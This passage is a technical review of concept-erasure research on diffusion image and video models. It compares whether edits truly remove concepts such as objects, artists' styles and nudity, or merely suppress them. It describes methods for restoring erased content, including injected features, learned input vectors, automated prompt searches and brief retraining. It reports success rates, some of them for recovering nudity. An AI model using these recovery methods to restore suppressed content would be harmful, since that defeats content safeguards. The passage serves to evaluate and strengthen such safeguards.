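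Shi and colleagues also tested whether the choice of cat features to add mattered. They repeated the audit with features that still responded to the concept after the edit, using the first rule for choosing blocks. The average recovery rate was 4 percent, compared with 22 percent for the weakened features and 2 percent for random ones. This fits the idea that the edit cuts off a signal that later layers can still use. But the surviving features were already active in the erased model, so adding more of them was unlikely to help as much.

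They also compared several other directions, with the second rule for choosing blocks. The table shows average recovery rates in percent.

| Source of the added direction | Objects | Styles | Characters and logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features weakened by the edit | 68 | 24 | 17 |
| Features chosen by SAeUron's score | 62 | 22 | 20 |
| Features with the largest response to the concept | 57 | 8 | 0 |
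| Average difference in activations | 20 | 37 | 4 |
| Linear classifier for the concept | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Features of another concept | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Random features | 4 | 1 | 1 |

SAeUron's score compares pictures with and without the concept, rather than the model before and after the edit. It does almost as well here as the before-and-after comparison, and it did better in a separate test on cats at a fixed strength, where the concept was recovered in 21 of 48 pictures compared with 8. So finding features that bring a concept back doesn't require knowing which ones the edit weakened.

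The linear classifier's poor result shows that a direction that detects a concept well may not produce it well. Suppose a cat in the image adds 1 to the first of two activations, and both activations also rise and fall together for unrelated reasons. The best classifier subtracts the second activation from the first to cancel the shared variation, so its direction is (1, −1). Adding this direction raises the first activation but also lowers the second, which a cat leaves unchanged.

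The plain average difference worked best for restoring styles. After ESD-u, it brought Monet back in 88 percent of pictures, where the direction built from sparse features had failed completely. The detector recognised Monet in only 47 percent of the original model's pictures for the same prompts, so the higher score probably reflects exaggerated brushwork. Even so, the zeros for Monet in the main table don't show that his style is gone.

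In a model trained with ESD-x to erase Van Gogh's style, even copying the original model's complete activations into three chosen blocks did not bring the style back. However, searching for new input vectors brought it back in every test picture.

### Tests on new scenes

Because the main results were exploratory, Shi and colleagues rebuilt the audit for cats erased with UCE and fixed every setting before generating pictures of new scenes. The detector found cats in 7 of 48 pictures after the intervention and in none with random features. That 15 percent is far below the 76 percent in the main table and too low to count as recovery under their rule. But this test kept all 48 cases, even though the original model's own picture passed in only 21. Relative to those 21, the intervention restored about a third of the cats.

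Three people also judged 20 pictures of each kind. At least two of them recognised a cat in 12 pictures made with the intervention, 2 made with random features, 1 from the erased model and 18 from the original model. In 10 of the 20 intervention pictures, the rest of the scene was right as well. This is the best evidence in the audit that whole cats can return, although it covers only one concept and one erasure method.

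A trial on a fast version of Flux was less convincing. After an edit had erased the English springer, the detector found the dog in 11 of 48 pictures when the intervention used the chosen features, 8 when it used random features and 6 without any intervention. It found the dog in 26 pictures from the original model. The average detector score rose slightly more with the chosen features than with random ones, but a difference of three pictures is weak evidence that the audit works on diffusion transformers.

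### Erased video models

*PROBE* (Xie, Zhang and Liu, 2026) looks for erased concepts that remain in models that generate video. The method keeps all the weights frozen and learns a few new input vectors from the original model's videos of the concept. The table shows how often a classifier's top choice was the erased object, averaged over ten objects in CogVideoX-2B. The original model scored 56.2 percent.

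| Method | What it changes | After erasure (%) | With learned vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegPrompt | guidance during sampling | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| SAFREE | activations during sampling | 14.5 | 19.5 |
| T2VUnlearning | weights | 7.4 | 10.3 |

Xie and colleagues argue that whatever comes back must already be in the frozen weights. This is necessarily true for NegPrompt and SAFREE, because neither method changes any weights. Only T2VUnlearning could have removed something, and the learned vectors added just three percentage points for that method. Golf balls rose from 14 to 24 percent and parachutes from 9 to 17, but garbage trucks and chain saws stayed at zero.

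The argument is also too strong. People use the same kind of learned vector to make a model draw things that weren't in its training data, such as their own dog. The vectors must then carry information about that dog, while the model contributes what it learned about dogs in general. A recovered object could also come from combining the learned vectors with related things the model can still draw. Learning vectors for an object that was never in the training data would show how much recovery to expect when the model has no memory of the object.

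The learned vectors restored little of the likeness of two politicians whose faces T2VUnlearning had erased. In the larger CogVideoX-5B, a measure of facial similarity to Donald Trump was 0.62 in the original model and 0.12 after erasure, and the learned vectors lowered it to about zero. Xie and colleagues suggest that the edit had almost completely removed this face. By their own rules, though, a failed recovery shows only that the model resists this kind of test.

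They also scored each frame separately. With NegPrompt and SAFREE, an erased parachute could be absent from one frame and visible a few frames later, and the learned vectors raised the peak scores. With T2VUnlearning, the scores stayed near zero throughout. Xie and colleagues think that the layers linking frames over time carry traces of the concept forward. They measured only the finished frames, so testing this explanation would require changing the activations of those layers. Because an erased concept can reappear within a clip, an average over the whole clip can hide frames in which the erasure failed.

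## Does erasure avoid a concept or destroy it?

Recovery experiments test whether an erased church comes back. Lu and colleagues also used what the model draws in place of the church to distinguish two kinds of erasure. In avoidance, the edit interferes with guidance, so the prompt no longer leads to a church even though the network could still draw one. In destruction, guidance still works, but the edit lowers the church's "unconditional likelihood", which is how readily the network draws one without a prompt.

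### What each kind of erasure should produce

With guidance, the chance of a picture $x$ is roughly proportional to

$$P(x)\,P(c\mid x)^{s}$$

where $P(x)$ is its probability without a prompt, $P(c\mid x)$ measures how well the prompt $c$ fits it, and $s$ is the guidance scale. Suppose a model can draw only four kinds of picture, the prompt is "church", and $s$ is 2. In this example, destruction cuts the unprompted share of churches from 5 to 0.01 percent, while avoidance makes the prompt fit every picture equally well.

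| Picture | Share without a prompt (%) | Fit with "church" | Original model (%) | After destruction (%) | After avoidance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 5 | 0.9 | 89 | 2 | 5 |
| Castle | 5 | 0.3 | 10 | 90 | 5 |
| Street | 45 | 0.03 | 1 | 8 | 45 |
| Dog | 45 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 45 |

When erasure destroys the concept of a church, the prompt still guides the model towards churches, so it draws the closest alternative, a castle, nearly every time. When erasure makes the model avoid the concept, it draws the same mixture of images as it would without a prompt. ESD goes further by also training the model to steer away from the concept.

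### Tracing the substitute

*Where Do Erased Concepts Go in Diffusion Models?*, an earlier workshop paper by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, calls a consistent substitute such as the castle a "memory sink". To look for one, they applied four erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 at increasing strength and generated 25 pictures from each concept's name. They turned the pictures into CLIP vectors, then measured how far the average vector had moved from the original model's and how widely the vectors were spread around their average.

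With gradient ascent, the average moved away steadily while the pictures stayed similar to one another. When the target was the English springer, for example, the model kept drawing one particular other dog. ESD-x and ESD-u changed the pictures abruptly at low strength and little more at higher strengths, and their results were much more varied. With Task Vector, the average also moved steadily, but the pictures were more varied than gradient ascent's and less so than ESD's.

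The gradient ascent result fits well with the concept being destroyed, but the steady movement is weak evidence because it could come from how each method defines strength. ESD trains the model towards a fixed target, and the model stops changing once it gets there. Gradient ascent has no target, so more steps always move the model further. Task Vector increases strength by multiplying one weight change by a larger number.

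Avoidance can also produce a consistent substitute, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. If UCE maps "church" to "building", the model will reliably draw buildings, even though the edit only redirects the word.

Lu and colleagues also checked whether four of the substitutes already existed in the original model. They learned an input vector that made each model draw the substitute, generated 100 pictures with it, and measured their distance from a reference. A smaller distance means a more consistent result. For the garbage truck's substitute, the distance was 2.76 in the original model and 3.87 in the edited one. The original was also closer for Van Gogh and the English springer, but slightly further away for the painter Thomas Kinkade. They conclude that the substitutes very likely existed before the edit. But a learned vector can make a model draw things it has never seen, so this test can't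 show that the original model would often have drawn the substitutes without one.

The methods may also differ because an edit is harder to reverse when it doesn't depend on a prompt. Lu and colleagues point out that gradient ascent and Task Vector learn from pictures, while ESD depends on a prompt. However, their gradient ascent trained on pictures together with their prompts, so it wasn't fully independent. The VisualErase experiments support this explanation, since training with an empty prompt made Van Gogh's style much harder to recover than training with captions did. The two explanations are compatible because training without a prompt directly changes the unconditional prediction.

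A more direct test of destruction would be to give each model noisy pictures of churches with an empty prompt and measure its error in predicting the noise. If the edit raises the error for churches but not for castles, it has made churches in particular less likely.

### Thorough erasure does more damage

Lu and colleagues also ran two automated searches for inputs that bring an erased object back, one that learned new input vectors and one that looked for prompts. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased object after these searches, and how often it recognised unrelated objects that each edit should not have affected.

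| Method | Erased object, learned vectors (%) | Erased object, prompt search (%) | Unrelated objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2 | 26.8 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 65.9 | 21.0 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 58.2 | 7.2 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 31.8 | 16.6 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 6.3 | 3.7 | 52.8 |
| Task Vector | 6.2 | 10.3 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 6.5 | 52.2 |

The three methods that best resist learned vectors also do the most damage to the model's ability to draw other objects, but that damage can't fully explain their resistance. The search for a vector succeeds in 71.2 percent of cases for UCE. If gradient ascent had reduced the model's ability to draw every object in the same proportion, from 75.0 to 52.2, the search would still succeed in about 50 percent of cases, but it succeeds in only 0.6 percent.

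Stronger erasure doesn't cause proportionally more damage, and much of the damage may be avoidable. ESD-u has less than half of UCE's recovery rate but loses only about five points on unrelated objects. VisualErase completely blocked an inversion probe with hardly any loss on ordinary captions, although nobody has tested it with these two searches.

Some of the evidence on Task Vector and ESD-u is also uncertain, because the two papers by Lu and colleagues assign the same numbers to different methods. In the workshop paper, the CLIP score for unrelated concepts is 30.7 for Task Vector and 29.4 for ESD-u, but the later paper swaps these two scores. For inpainting, the workshop paper gives 23.9 for gradient ascent, 24.8 for Task Vector and 25.9 for ESD-u, which suggested that destruction had removed more knowledge. The later paper gives 24.8 for gradient ascent, 25.9 for Task Vector and 23.9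 for ESD-u, so ESD-u is now the worst of the three at filling in the concept it erased.

Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods, including UCE and both versions of ESD, avoid a concept rather than destroy it. Gradient ascent is their clearest example of destruction. STEREO is harder to classify, since it resists both searches but often completes an object the original model has begun.

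### Measuring how hard a concept is to reach

Zhu's single-author preprint reaches a different conclusion about ESD. It tries to measure how improbable a concept has become with a quantity called the barrier:

$$B = -\log P(\text{concept})$$

If a model draws the concept in one picture out of eight, the barrier is ln 8, or about 2.1. In theory, the barrier also equals the minimum amount of pushing needed to make every run end with the concept, provided the sampler adds random noise and the pushes can respond to it. Rarer concepts therefore need more pushing.

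In practice, Zhu looks for one push $u_t$ per sampling step that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t \|u_t\|^2\,\Delta t + \lambda \max\big(0,\ \tau - h(x)\big)$$

where $h(x)$ is a detector's score for the finished picture, $\tau$ is the score it has to reach, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for falling short. The main version requires two detectors, CLIP and DINOv2, to agree, because a single detector can respond to a picture that doesn't really show the concept. The weights stay frozen, and the audit uses the concept's own prompt with a guidance scale of 7.5 on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

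The median barrier was 209.7 for five ESD models and 116.2 for eight UCE models, compared with near zero for unedited models. The pushes brought the concept back in all eight UCE models but only two of the five ESD models. For the other three, Zhu used the value from the best failed attempt.

To test whether these numbers predict behaviour, Zhu generated 1,500 ordinary pictures from each of several models and counted how often other detectors found the erased concept. Across 18 combinations of concept and method, the rank correlation between the barrier and this leak rate was −0.76. The next table shows seven of the combinations. If the barriers were calibrated, they would match the last column.

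| Object | Method | Estimated barrier | Leak rate (%) | −ln(leak rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | UCE | 75.9 | 85.9 | 0.15 |
| Church | RECE | 279.4 | 7.0 | 2.7 |
| Garbage truck | UCE | 90.0 | 76.7 | 0.27 |
| Garbage truck | RECE | 268.7 | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| Parachute | UCE | 156.3 | 21.4 | 1.5 |
| Parachute | RECE | 283.8 | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| Gas pump | UCE | 286 | 26 | 1.3 |

The estimates are far too high. If the barrier were really 279, nobody would ever see a church from the RECE model, but it drew churches in 7 percent of its pictures. Zhu says only the rankings are meaningful, because the search for small pushes stops early. More computation lowered the estimate for churches after RECE from 240 to 146 in one test, and the estimate for gas pumps after UCE from 286 to 152.

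Averaging over starting noises could cause a similar error even with a perfect search. Suppose 93 of 100 starting noises each need a push of 300 to produce a church, and the other seven produce one without a push. The average push is 279, but the model draws a church 7 percent of the time, so the real barrier is 2.7. The comparison between RECE and UCE used only three starting noises per model, so it could easily have missed any that need no push.

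The leak rates also depend on a lenient rule, which counts a picture as containing a church if "church" is among the classifier's top five labels. This may partly explain why UCE leaked churches in 85.9 percent of pictures here, while Lu and colleagues, who used the top label alone, found an average of 4.4 percent for UCE across ten objects.

In all 18 comparisons within a concept, the method with the higher barrier leaked less. But 11 of these involved SLD, which barely erased the objects and had a barrier near zero. Only seven compared two methods that change the weights. A much simpler measure, the distance between the edited key and value matrices and the originals, ranked the methods almost as well (18 of 19 comparisons, with one concept held out at a time). Unlike this distance, the barrier doesn't require the original weights, but for weight edits its ranking may mainly reflect the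 size of the edit.

The audit can also show when the pushes matter. For parachutes after UCE, the total amount of pushing was 84, of which 82 came in the first half of the steps. Those early pushes alone always brought the parachute back, which is consistent with UCE mostly stopping the parachute from starting to form. For churches after RECE, almost all the pushing was also early, but removing the pushes from either half prevented recovery. So RECE also seems to affect how the model finishes a church, though overcoming this takes little pushing.

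To improve the edits, Zhu converted the recovered pictures, together with ordinary pictures in which the concept had leaked, into text vectors and erased those vectors with UCE's formula. This lowered the leak rate for churches after RECE from 7.1 to 2.1 percent. Erasing the same number of random vectors instead raised it to 8.8 percent, and erasing the word "church" again raised it to 28.5 percent. For golf balls after UCE, the leak rate fell from about 81 to 4.1 percent, compared with 53.8 percent for random vectors. The text vectors that still produce an object therefore differ from the one for its name. The repair also noticeably changed unrelated pictures, which had an FID of 89 relative to those from the earlier church model.

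### Does ESD remove the concept or push against it?

Zhu argues that ESD removes the concept from the score field (the network's noise predictions across all latents), while Lu and colleagues classify ESD as avoiding the concept. The disagreement is sharper because the audit used ESD-x, which was much easier to reverse than ESD-u in Lu and colleagues' tests.

The most likely explanation is that the audit keeps the concept's prompt and guidance on. In the numerical example from the section on guidance, the original model's guided prediction was 2.45, a blank prompt gave 0.2, and ESD gave −2.05. To get back to 2.45, the pushes must add 2.25 to a model that treats the concept's name like a blank prompt, but 4.5 to the ESD model. The barrier grows with the square of the push, so it is about 2.5 for the first model and 10.1 for ESD. ESD's barrier would therefore be four times as high even if both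 networks could draw the concept equally well without its name.

Zhu also checked that ESD hadn't damaged the model in general. On unrelated prompts, the edited model's CLIP score was 0.259, compared with 0.262 for the original. This rules out severe general damage, but ESD could still be guiding the model away from one concept.

Zhu takes SLD's low barrier as evidence that the concept is intact, which must be true because SLD doesn't change the weights. But churches, parachutes and garbage trucks still appeared in 97 to 100 percent of SLD's pictures, so its guidance was barely suppressing them. Stronger guidance would presumably raise the barrier without changing the weights, so a high barrier can't show that the network itself has lost the concept.

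Both sets of results make sense if ESD-x makes a concept hard to reach through its own name but still reachable in other ways, which is avoidance by Lu and colleagues' definition. Zhu's data include models like this, with high barriers but little resistance to text searches. In *M-ErasureBench*, inversion with an empty prompt also recovered objects from ESD models in over 90 percent of cases.

Zhu also provides little of the ESD evidence that matters most for named concepts. The five ESD models appear to cover only painters' styles, but none of the 18 leak tests involves a style. Only one of those tests includes ESD, and it concerns nudity.

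Rerunning the audit with an empty prompt and no guidance would help settle the question. The original model's barrier would no longer be near zero, because the model seldom draws a church unprompted, so the relevant measure would be how much each edit raises the barrier above the original's. If ESD-x hardly raises it and gradient ascent raises it a lot, the audit would support Lu and colleagues' classification.

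### Bringing a concept back with brief training

Another way to test an edit is to train the erased model briefly and see how quickly the concept returns. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, did this with ESD and UCE on Stable Diffusion 1.4. After ESD, a classifier recognised the ten erased objects in an average of 0.5 percent of pictures. This rose to 76.7 percent after training with ESD's objective reversed and to 47.0 percent after training on a few pictures of the object, compared with 74.9 percent in the original model. For UCE, it rose from 11.2 percent to 48.8 percent with the reversed objective and 58.3 percent with pictures. (The text gives 59.0 for the reversed objective, but the ten results average 48.8.) In a timing test with one object, training took less than seven minutes. Liu and Zhang conclude that the edits leave the concept largely intact, but training on pictures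 shows the model what the concept looks like. After ESD, such training raised the average CLIP score for five painters' styles to 0.67, three times the original model's 0.22, so the models probably copied the training pictures. The reversed objective needs no pictures of the concept, but it is unclear from the formula whether the training target comes from the erased model or the original. If it comes from the original, the training teaches the concept again.

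### What a model without the concept would do

To interpret any of these recovery rates, we need to know how a model that never learned the concept behaves. Fuchi and Takagi call this a "retrain model", one trained on the same data without any examples of the concept. For the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat, the training data would be the full dataset minus the pictures of her.

*Opt-In Art* (2024) trains a text-to-image model, Blank Canvas Diffusion, only on photographs, and then trains a small adapter on a few works by one artist. In user studies and on automatic measures, the adapted model imitates the artist about as well as leading models whose training data included large amounts of art.

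If a model trained only on photographs can learn an artistic style from a few examples, an erased model could do so too, even if the edit had removed the style completely. Quick recovery is therefore much weaker evidence that the erased model retained the style. Experimenters would have to compare how much training each model needs. If the erased model takes 50 steps and the photograph-only model takes 500, the erased model has probably retained something useful. If both take 500, the erased model's recovery is no evidence that it retained the style.

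The same comparison would help with the other probes, but none of the recovery studies discussed here includes a never-trained model. With one, the share of a concept that survives an edit could be estimated as

$$\frac{r_{\text{erased}} - r_{\text{never}}}{r_{\text{original}} - r_{\text{never}}}$$

where each $r$ is the recovery rate for one model under the same probe. Suppose a probe brings out the concept in 80 percent of pictures from the original model, 70 percent from the erased one and 50 percent from the never-trained one. The result is 20/30, or about two thirds. Without the last model, a recovery rate of 70 percent might seem to show that almost everything had survived.

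The baseline would probably differ a lot between probes. It should be higher when a probe supplies part of the object, as a half-finished latent does, than when it adds only random noise.

Learned vectors should sometimes produce even an object the model has never seen, but after gradient ascent they brought the erased object back in only 0.6 percent of cases. The edited model may therefore be worse at drawing the object than a model that was never trained on pictures of it. If so, gradient ascent has trained the model to fail at drawing the object rather than restoring the model to the state it would have been in without those pictures.

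Lu and colleagues leave open whether erasing Van Gogh should affect similar painters such as Edvard Munch. Comparing the edited model with one trained on Munch's paintings but not Van Gogh's would also give a practical answer, since the edited model should imitate Munch as well as the other model does. Someone would still have to decide what counts as a Van Gogh in the training data, because removing every picture captioned with his name would leave unlabelled copies and the work of his imitators.

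### What would count as removal?

The weakest definition of erasure requires only that the model doesn't draw the concept when the prompt names it. Several methods come close to meeting it. STEREO met it in all of Lu and colleagues' object tests, and Zhu found no golf balls in 1,500 pictures from a RECE model. But meeting this definition doesn't guarantee that the concept is gone, since learned vectors often brought back objects that RECE had erased.

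Liu and Zhang propose a much stricter rule, under which a concept hasn't been removed if small changes to the weights and the prompt can give it any probability above zero. This is too strict to be useful, because a sampler that starts from random noise gives almost every picture some tiny probability, so even an untrained model would fail. Requiring resistance to a fixed set of probes is more practical. Gradient ascent comes closest to meeting that standard in Lu and colleagues' tests, but it fails if the model must also stay good at drawing other things.

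Another definition of destruction requires that the model be unlikely to generate the concept when the prompt doesn't name it. Rusanovsky and colleagues measured the likelihood of individual starting noises, which can't show whether a model meets this definition. Gradient ascent, Task Vector and VisualErase are the best candidates, but confirming that they meet it would require measuring the concept's probability with an empty prompt.

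The most meaningful definition of erasure is that the edited model behaves like one trained without the concept, both when someone probes for the concept and when someone tries to teach it again. This would rule out hidden knowledge and the excessive damage that gradient ascent may cause. No method has been shown to meet this definition, because the comparison requires training a second model from scratch. That would be very expensive for Stable Diffusion, but researchers could do it with a small model and a few concepts, then check which probes that need less compute give the same result.

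## Whether nudity and violence can be localized like named styles and objects

Churches and Van Gogh's paintings are convenient test concepts because each has a name and people mostly agree on what counts as an example. Developers often have stronger reasons to erase nudity and violence, but these concepts have much vaguer boundaries. Five differences from named styles and objects could make nudity and violence harder to locate and remove, and researchers have tested only some of these differences.

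| Possible reason | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| No single name covers the concept | tested for nudity, with one ESD edit |
| It can appear when the prompt doesn't ask for it | tested for nudity |
| Detectors disagree about what counts | measured for nudity |
| It shares features with things to keep, such as people, skin, blood or weapons | indirect evidence for nudity only |
| It takes many visual forms | conjecture |

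### Names, shared features and visual forms

An edit that targets one word may miss other words that produce the same images, as *AEGIS* found for nudity. Targeting the whole group of words made the nudity edit much more robust. Named concepts have a milder version of this problem. For example, a painting's title brought back Van Gogh's style after an edit with DiffQuickFix.

Lee and colleagues provide the best evidence for shared features. In their tests, erasing nudity with DiffQuickFix made the model worse at following ordinary captions, whereas erasing named styles and objects did little damage in the method's original tests. Differences between the two papers' tests could explain some of the gap.

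ConceptPrune's settings suggest that nudity is not spread more widely through the network than Van Gogh's style. Chavhan and colleagues considered the top 2 percent of the weights leading to each output when they erased a style or an object, but only the top 1 percent for nudity, which should have needed more pruning if it were more spread out. But they may have chosen the lower value to protect the people in the pictures. When they used 5 percent to change a person's apparent gender, the edit sometimes removed the person altogether.

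Yang and colleagues show "concept neurons" for nudity alongside those for a tench, a church and Van Gogh. Their rule always picks the five channels in a layer whose activation ESD reduced most, so it would return five channels even for a concept spread widely across the network. The result is therefore not evidence that nudity is as localized as the other three concepts.

These studies don't test whether nudity is hard to locate because it takes many forms. One could select features using only photographs, then check whether removing them also erases nudity in paintings and statues. If it didn't, the model probably represents nudity in several separate ways.

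### Localized methods on the I2P benchmark

Most nudity tests use I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that the SLD paper introduced. The prompts cover several kinds of inappropriate content, including violence, and usually don't ask for it explicitly. Only a minority lead to nudity. Chavhan and colleagues report 796 pictures with nudity from unedited Stable Diffusion and 47 after ConceptPrune, a reduction of 94.1 percent, compared with 88 percent for ESD and 85.6 percent for UCE. The ESD paper reports the same 796 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the baseline may come from there, although ConceptPrune edits version 1.5.

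By this measure, ConceptPrune handles nudity about as well as styles and objects. It does much worse when software searches for prompts that bring the concept back. The next table uses Chavhan and colleagues' results to show the percentage of searches that succeeded. The objects are a parachute, a tench, a garbage truck and a church.

| Method | Van Gogh | Average of four objects | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|
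| ESD | 32 | 43.5 | 76.1 |
| UCE | 94 | 42.8 | 93.2 |
| ConceptPrune | 2 | 16.7 | 64.8 |

Pruning blocked nearly all searches for Van Gogh's style but only about a third of those for nudity. The pruned weights may therefore cover fewer of the ways the model can produce nudity. Searches for nudity may also succeed more easily because NudeNet needs to find only one exposed body part, while an object has to be prominent enough for a classifier to name it.

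Cassano and colleagues report even better results for SAeUron, with detected body parts on I2P falling from 743 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 18, a reduction of 97.6 percent, but Wu and colleagues' rerun of SAeUron left far more parts. The 97.6 percent reduction is about as high as SAeUron's success rate for styles in Cywiński and Deja's tests, and higher than its rate for objects, but a fall in the number of detected parts isn't the same as a success rate.

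SAEmnesia left 47 detected parts when it suppressed one feature and 9 when it suppressed two. Evidently, a few features can control most nudity. SAEmnesia's training is meant to concentrate each concept in a single feature, but the second feature's large effect suggests that this didn't fully work for nudity.

These low counts came with a serious loss of image quality. A vision-language model found artefacts in 98 percent of SAEmnesia's pictures after nudity removal. With PER, which replaces the marked activations instead of steering them, the share of pictures with artefacts fell to 39.7 percent and the number of detected parts fell from 47 to 27. Ruined pictures therefore can't fully explain SAEmnesia's low count. For SAeUron, PER left 21 parts, about as many as steering did. The features seem to locate nudity in the picture well enough for either steering or replacement to suppress most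 of it.

Kim and Ghadiyaram's *Concept Steerers* targets both nudity and violence, but it changes only the text vectors, so it can't show where the denoising network forms such content.

### What the detectors count

Of the 743 body parts detected in the original model's pictures, 381 were armpits, bellies or feet, which also appear in pictures of people in summer clothes. Cassano and colleagues point out that this is why bellies and armpits are the most persistent detections after erasure. A method could therefore remove every nude and still have a count well above zero. A method could also lower its count by making the model draw fewer people.

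Zhu compared NudeNet, which looks for body parts, with a second detector that classifies the whole picture. For each version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 tested, Zhu generated 1,500 pictures from explicit prompts and one picture for each of the 931 prompts in I2P's sexual category. The table shows the percentage of pictures each detector flagged.

| Model | Explicit prompts, NudeNet | Explicit prompts, second detector | I2P, NudeNet | I2P, second detector |
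|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.2 | 44.3 | 19.7 | 22.2 |
| SLD | 85.5 | 43.1 | 14.1 | 17.9 |
| UCE | 16.4 | 20.2 | 9.9 | 15.5 |
| ESD-x | 9.8 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| RECE | 1.4 | – | 1.4 | 4.3 |

With explicit prompts, the methods rank in the same order under both detectors, but UCE's rate is 19 percent of the original model's under NudeNet and 46 percent under the second detector. On I2P, even whether ESD-x or RECE appears to erase more depends on the detector.

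A third detector, based on CLIP, flagged between 29 and 99 percent of pictures in sets where NudeNet flagged between 0.8 and 18 percent. Agreement on individual pictures was poor, with a Cohen's kappa of at most 0.21 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). Object classifiers can agree much more closely. Two of them gave rates of 7.1 and 6.5 percent for churches generated by a RECE model.

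False alarms matter most when nudity is rare. Zhu estimated that if NudeNet correctly identifies 95 to 99 percent of harmless pictures and 90 to 98 percent of nudes, the true nudity rate with explicit prompts is between 0 and 0.45 percent for RECE and between 12.3 and 17.3 percent for UCE.

### Nudity that the prompt doesn't ask for

The same table suggests that unrequested nudity is harder to remove. UCE lowered the NudeNet rate by about four fifths with explicit prompts but only by half on I2P. The second detector shows the same pattern, with reductions of 54 and 30 percent. One would expect this from an edit that changes how the model responds to particular words, since the I2P prompts may lead to nudity through other words.

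ESD-x shows no such difference when measured with NudeNet. About a tenth of the original nudity remained for both kinds of prompt. This is surprising because Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for content that can appear without being named. Cassano and colleagues' counts on all of I2P fit that recommendation better, with 315 body parts detected for ESD-x and 123 for ESD-u. The two papers may have used different ESD-x models or settings.

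SLD produced nudity six times as often with explicit prompts as with I2P prompts. Zhu infers that its guidance works mainly on prompts like those its developers tuned it for. But most of the difference comes from the prompts themselves, since the original model also produced nudity 4.5 times as often with the explicit ones. SLD does work better on I2P, where it reduced the original model's nudity rate by 28 percent, compared with 3 percent for explicit prompts.

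### Is nudity harder to erase than an object?

Zhu's leakage rates are little evidence that nudity is especially hard to erase. With explicit prompts, the UCE model produced nudity in 16.4 percent of pictures, a lower rate than for any of the five objects tested with UCE. RECE's rate for nudity was 1.4 percent, close to its rates for parachutes and garbage trucks and well below its rate for churches.

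However, Zhu's rule for counting objects is lenient. By Lu and colleagues' stricter rule, erased objects appear in less than 5 percent of the pictures UCE models generate, on average, which would make nudity harder for UCE to erase than most objects. The comparison therefore depends on how strictly each concept is counted.

Zhu's barrier, which estimates how hard a model must be pushed to bring back an erased concept, makes the comparison even less clear. The UCE model drew churches about five times as often as nudity, although its barrier was much higher for churches (75.9) than for nudity (3.9). The barrier did rank the methods for erasing nudity correctly, rising from 3.9 for UCE to 75.5 for ESD and 224.5 for RECE, but it is much less reliable for comparing different concepts.

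Zhu's extra edit, which erases the text vectors that still produce a concept, made UCE much more effective against nudity. NudeNet then flagged none of 1,500 new pictures, which puts the rate below about 0.25 percent, and the second detector flagged 0.1 percent. Erasing the same number of random vectors lowered the rate from 16.2 to 1.4 percent, which matches RECE's result. Erasing random vectors had helped much less with golf balls and not at all with churches, so nudity was easier to suppress further than either object.

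The result of 0 in 1,500 shows that UCE's type of edit can suppress nudity, but it is weak evidence of removal. The test pictures started from new noise, but it isn't clear that their prompts were new, and Zhu reports no I2P result for the repaired model. Another version of the extra edit raised the rate to 87.2 percent, almost as high as in the unedited model. UCE had evidently left the network able to generate nudity, and small changes to the same cross-attention matrices could either suppress or restore it.

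Shi and colleagues' SAE-Audit points in the same direction. After they added activation patterns from the original model, a detector found nudity in the following shares of pictures from models that had stopped producing it:

| Erasure method | Nudity detected again (%) | With random features (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 48 | 0 |
| UCE | 59 | 5 |
| ESD-x | 71 | 6 |
| SPEED | 74 | 0 |
| MACE | 77 | 0 |

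The original model's rate was 91 percent. With one fixed rule for choosing layers, the average recovery rate for nudity was 66 percent, almost the same as for objects and far higher than for styles. All five nudity results passed an automatic check that the rest of the scene had stayed similar, though this check is easier to pass for nudity than for a bicycle because the person is usually in the scene already.

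Nudity and objects differed more when Shi and colleagues selected features by two other rules. Both rules worked nearly as well as the main one for objects, but recovered nudity in only 5 and 21 percent of cases on average. The features that respond most strongly to nudity may also respond to bodies and skin in general, which would explain why adding them didn't reliably produce nudity. That would fit the idea of shared features, but nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the nudity averages come from only five erased models.

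### Filtering the training data instead

Stable Diffusion 2's developers filtered explicit pictures out of its training data, so it offers a rough comparison with a model that has seen much less nudity. On I2P, Cassano and colleagues list 586 detected body parts for version 2.1 and 743 for version 1.4, a reduction of only 21 percent. The reduction is 28 percent if armpits, bellies and feet are left out. Version 2.1 isn't the strictest test of filtering, because Stability AI relaxed the filter after version 2.0.

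Most of the edits, including UCE (182) and MACE (111), left far fewer detected body parts than filtering the training data did. A filter that removes the most explicit pictures may still leave statues, paintings, swimwear and some photographs that it fails to recognise, and the network could learn enough from these to produce nudity. An edit can instead train the model specifically not to produce it.

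Stable Diffusion 2, which was trained on filtered data, is a useful baseline for prompt searches. In Chavhan and colleagues' tests, such searches produced nudity in 73.8 percent of cases with Stable Diffusion 2 and 76.1 percent with an ESD model. Because the rates are so similar, a successful search against an ESD model doesn't show that the edit left all of the original knowledge in place. On two published sets of hostile prompts, Stable Diffusion 2 produced only 1.8 and 26.8 percent less nudity than the original model, while ConceptPrune produced 85.2 and 95.6 percent less.

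Stable Diffusion 2 is a poor substitute for a model that never learned the concept of nudity. Its training data probably still contained some nudity, and its text encoder differs from version 1.4's, which could change the results of both I2P and the searches. A cleaner experiment would train two otherwise identical models, one on the full data and one on filtered data, and measure how much nudity the filter missed.

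### Violence

The studies discussed here provide very little evidence about where diffusion models represent violence. Chavhan and colleagues, Zhu, and Shi and colleagues all tested nudity but not violence. In another study, He and colleagues also tried removing violence, but their detailed comparison covered only nudity. Li, Shen and colleagues reported only the combined effect of their vectors for violence and sexual content, so it isn't clear how well the violence vector worked.

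Results for nudity may not carry over to violence. A detector can find nudity by looking for particular body parts, and PER can replace the positions where they appear. Violence often depends on what people are doing to one another, so a picture can show it without blood or weapons, and a knife that would be threatening in a fight is harmless in a kitchen.

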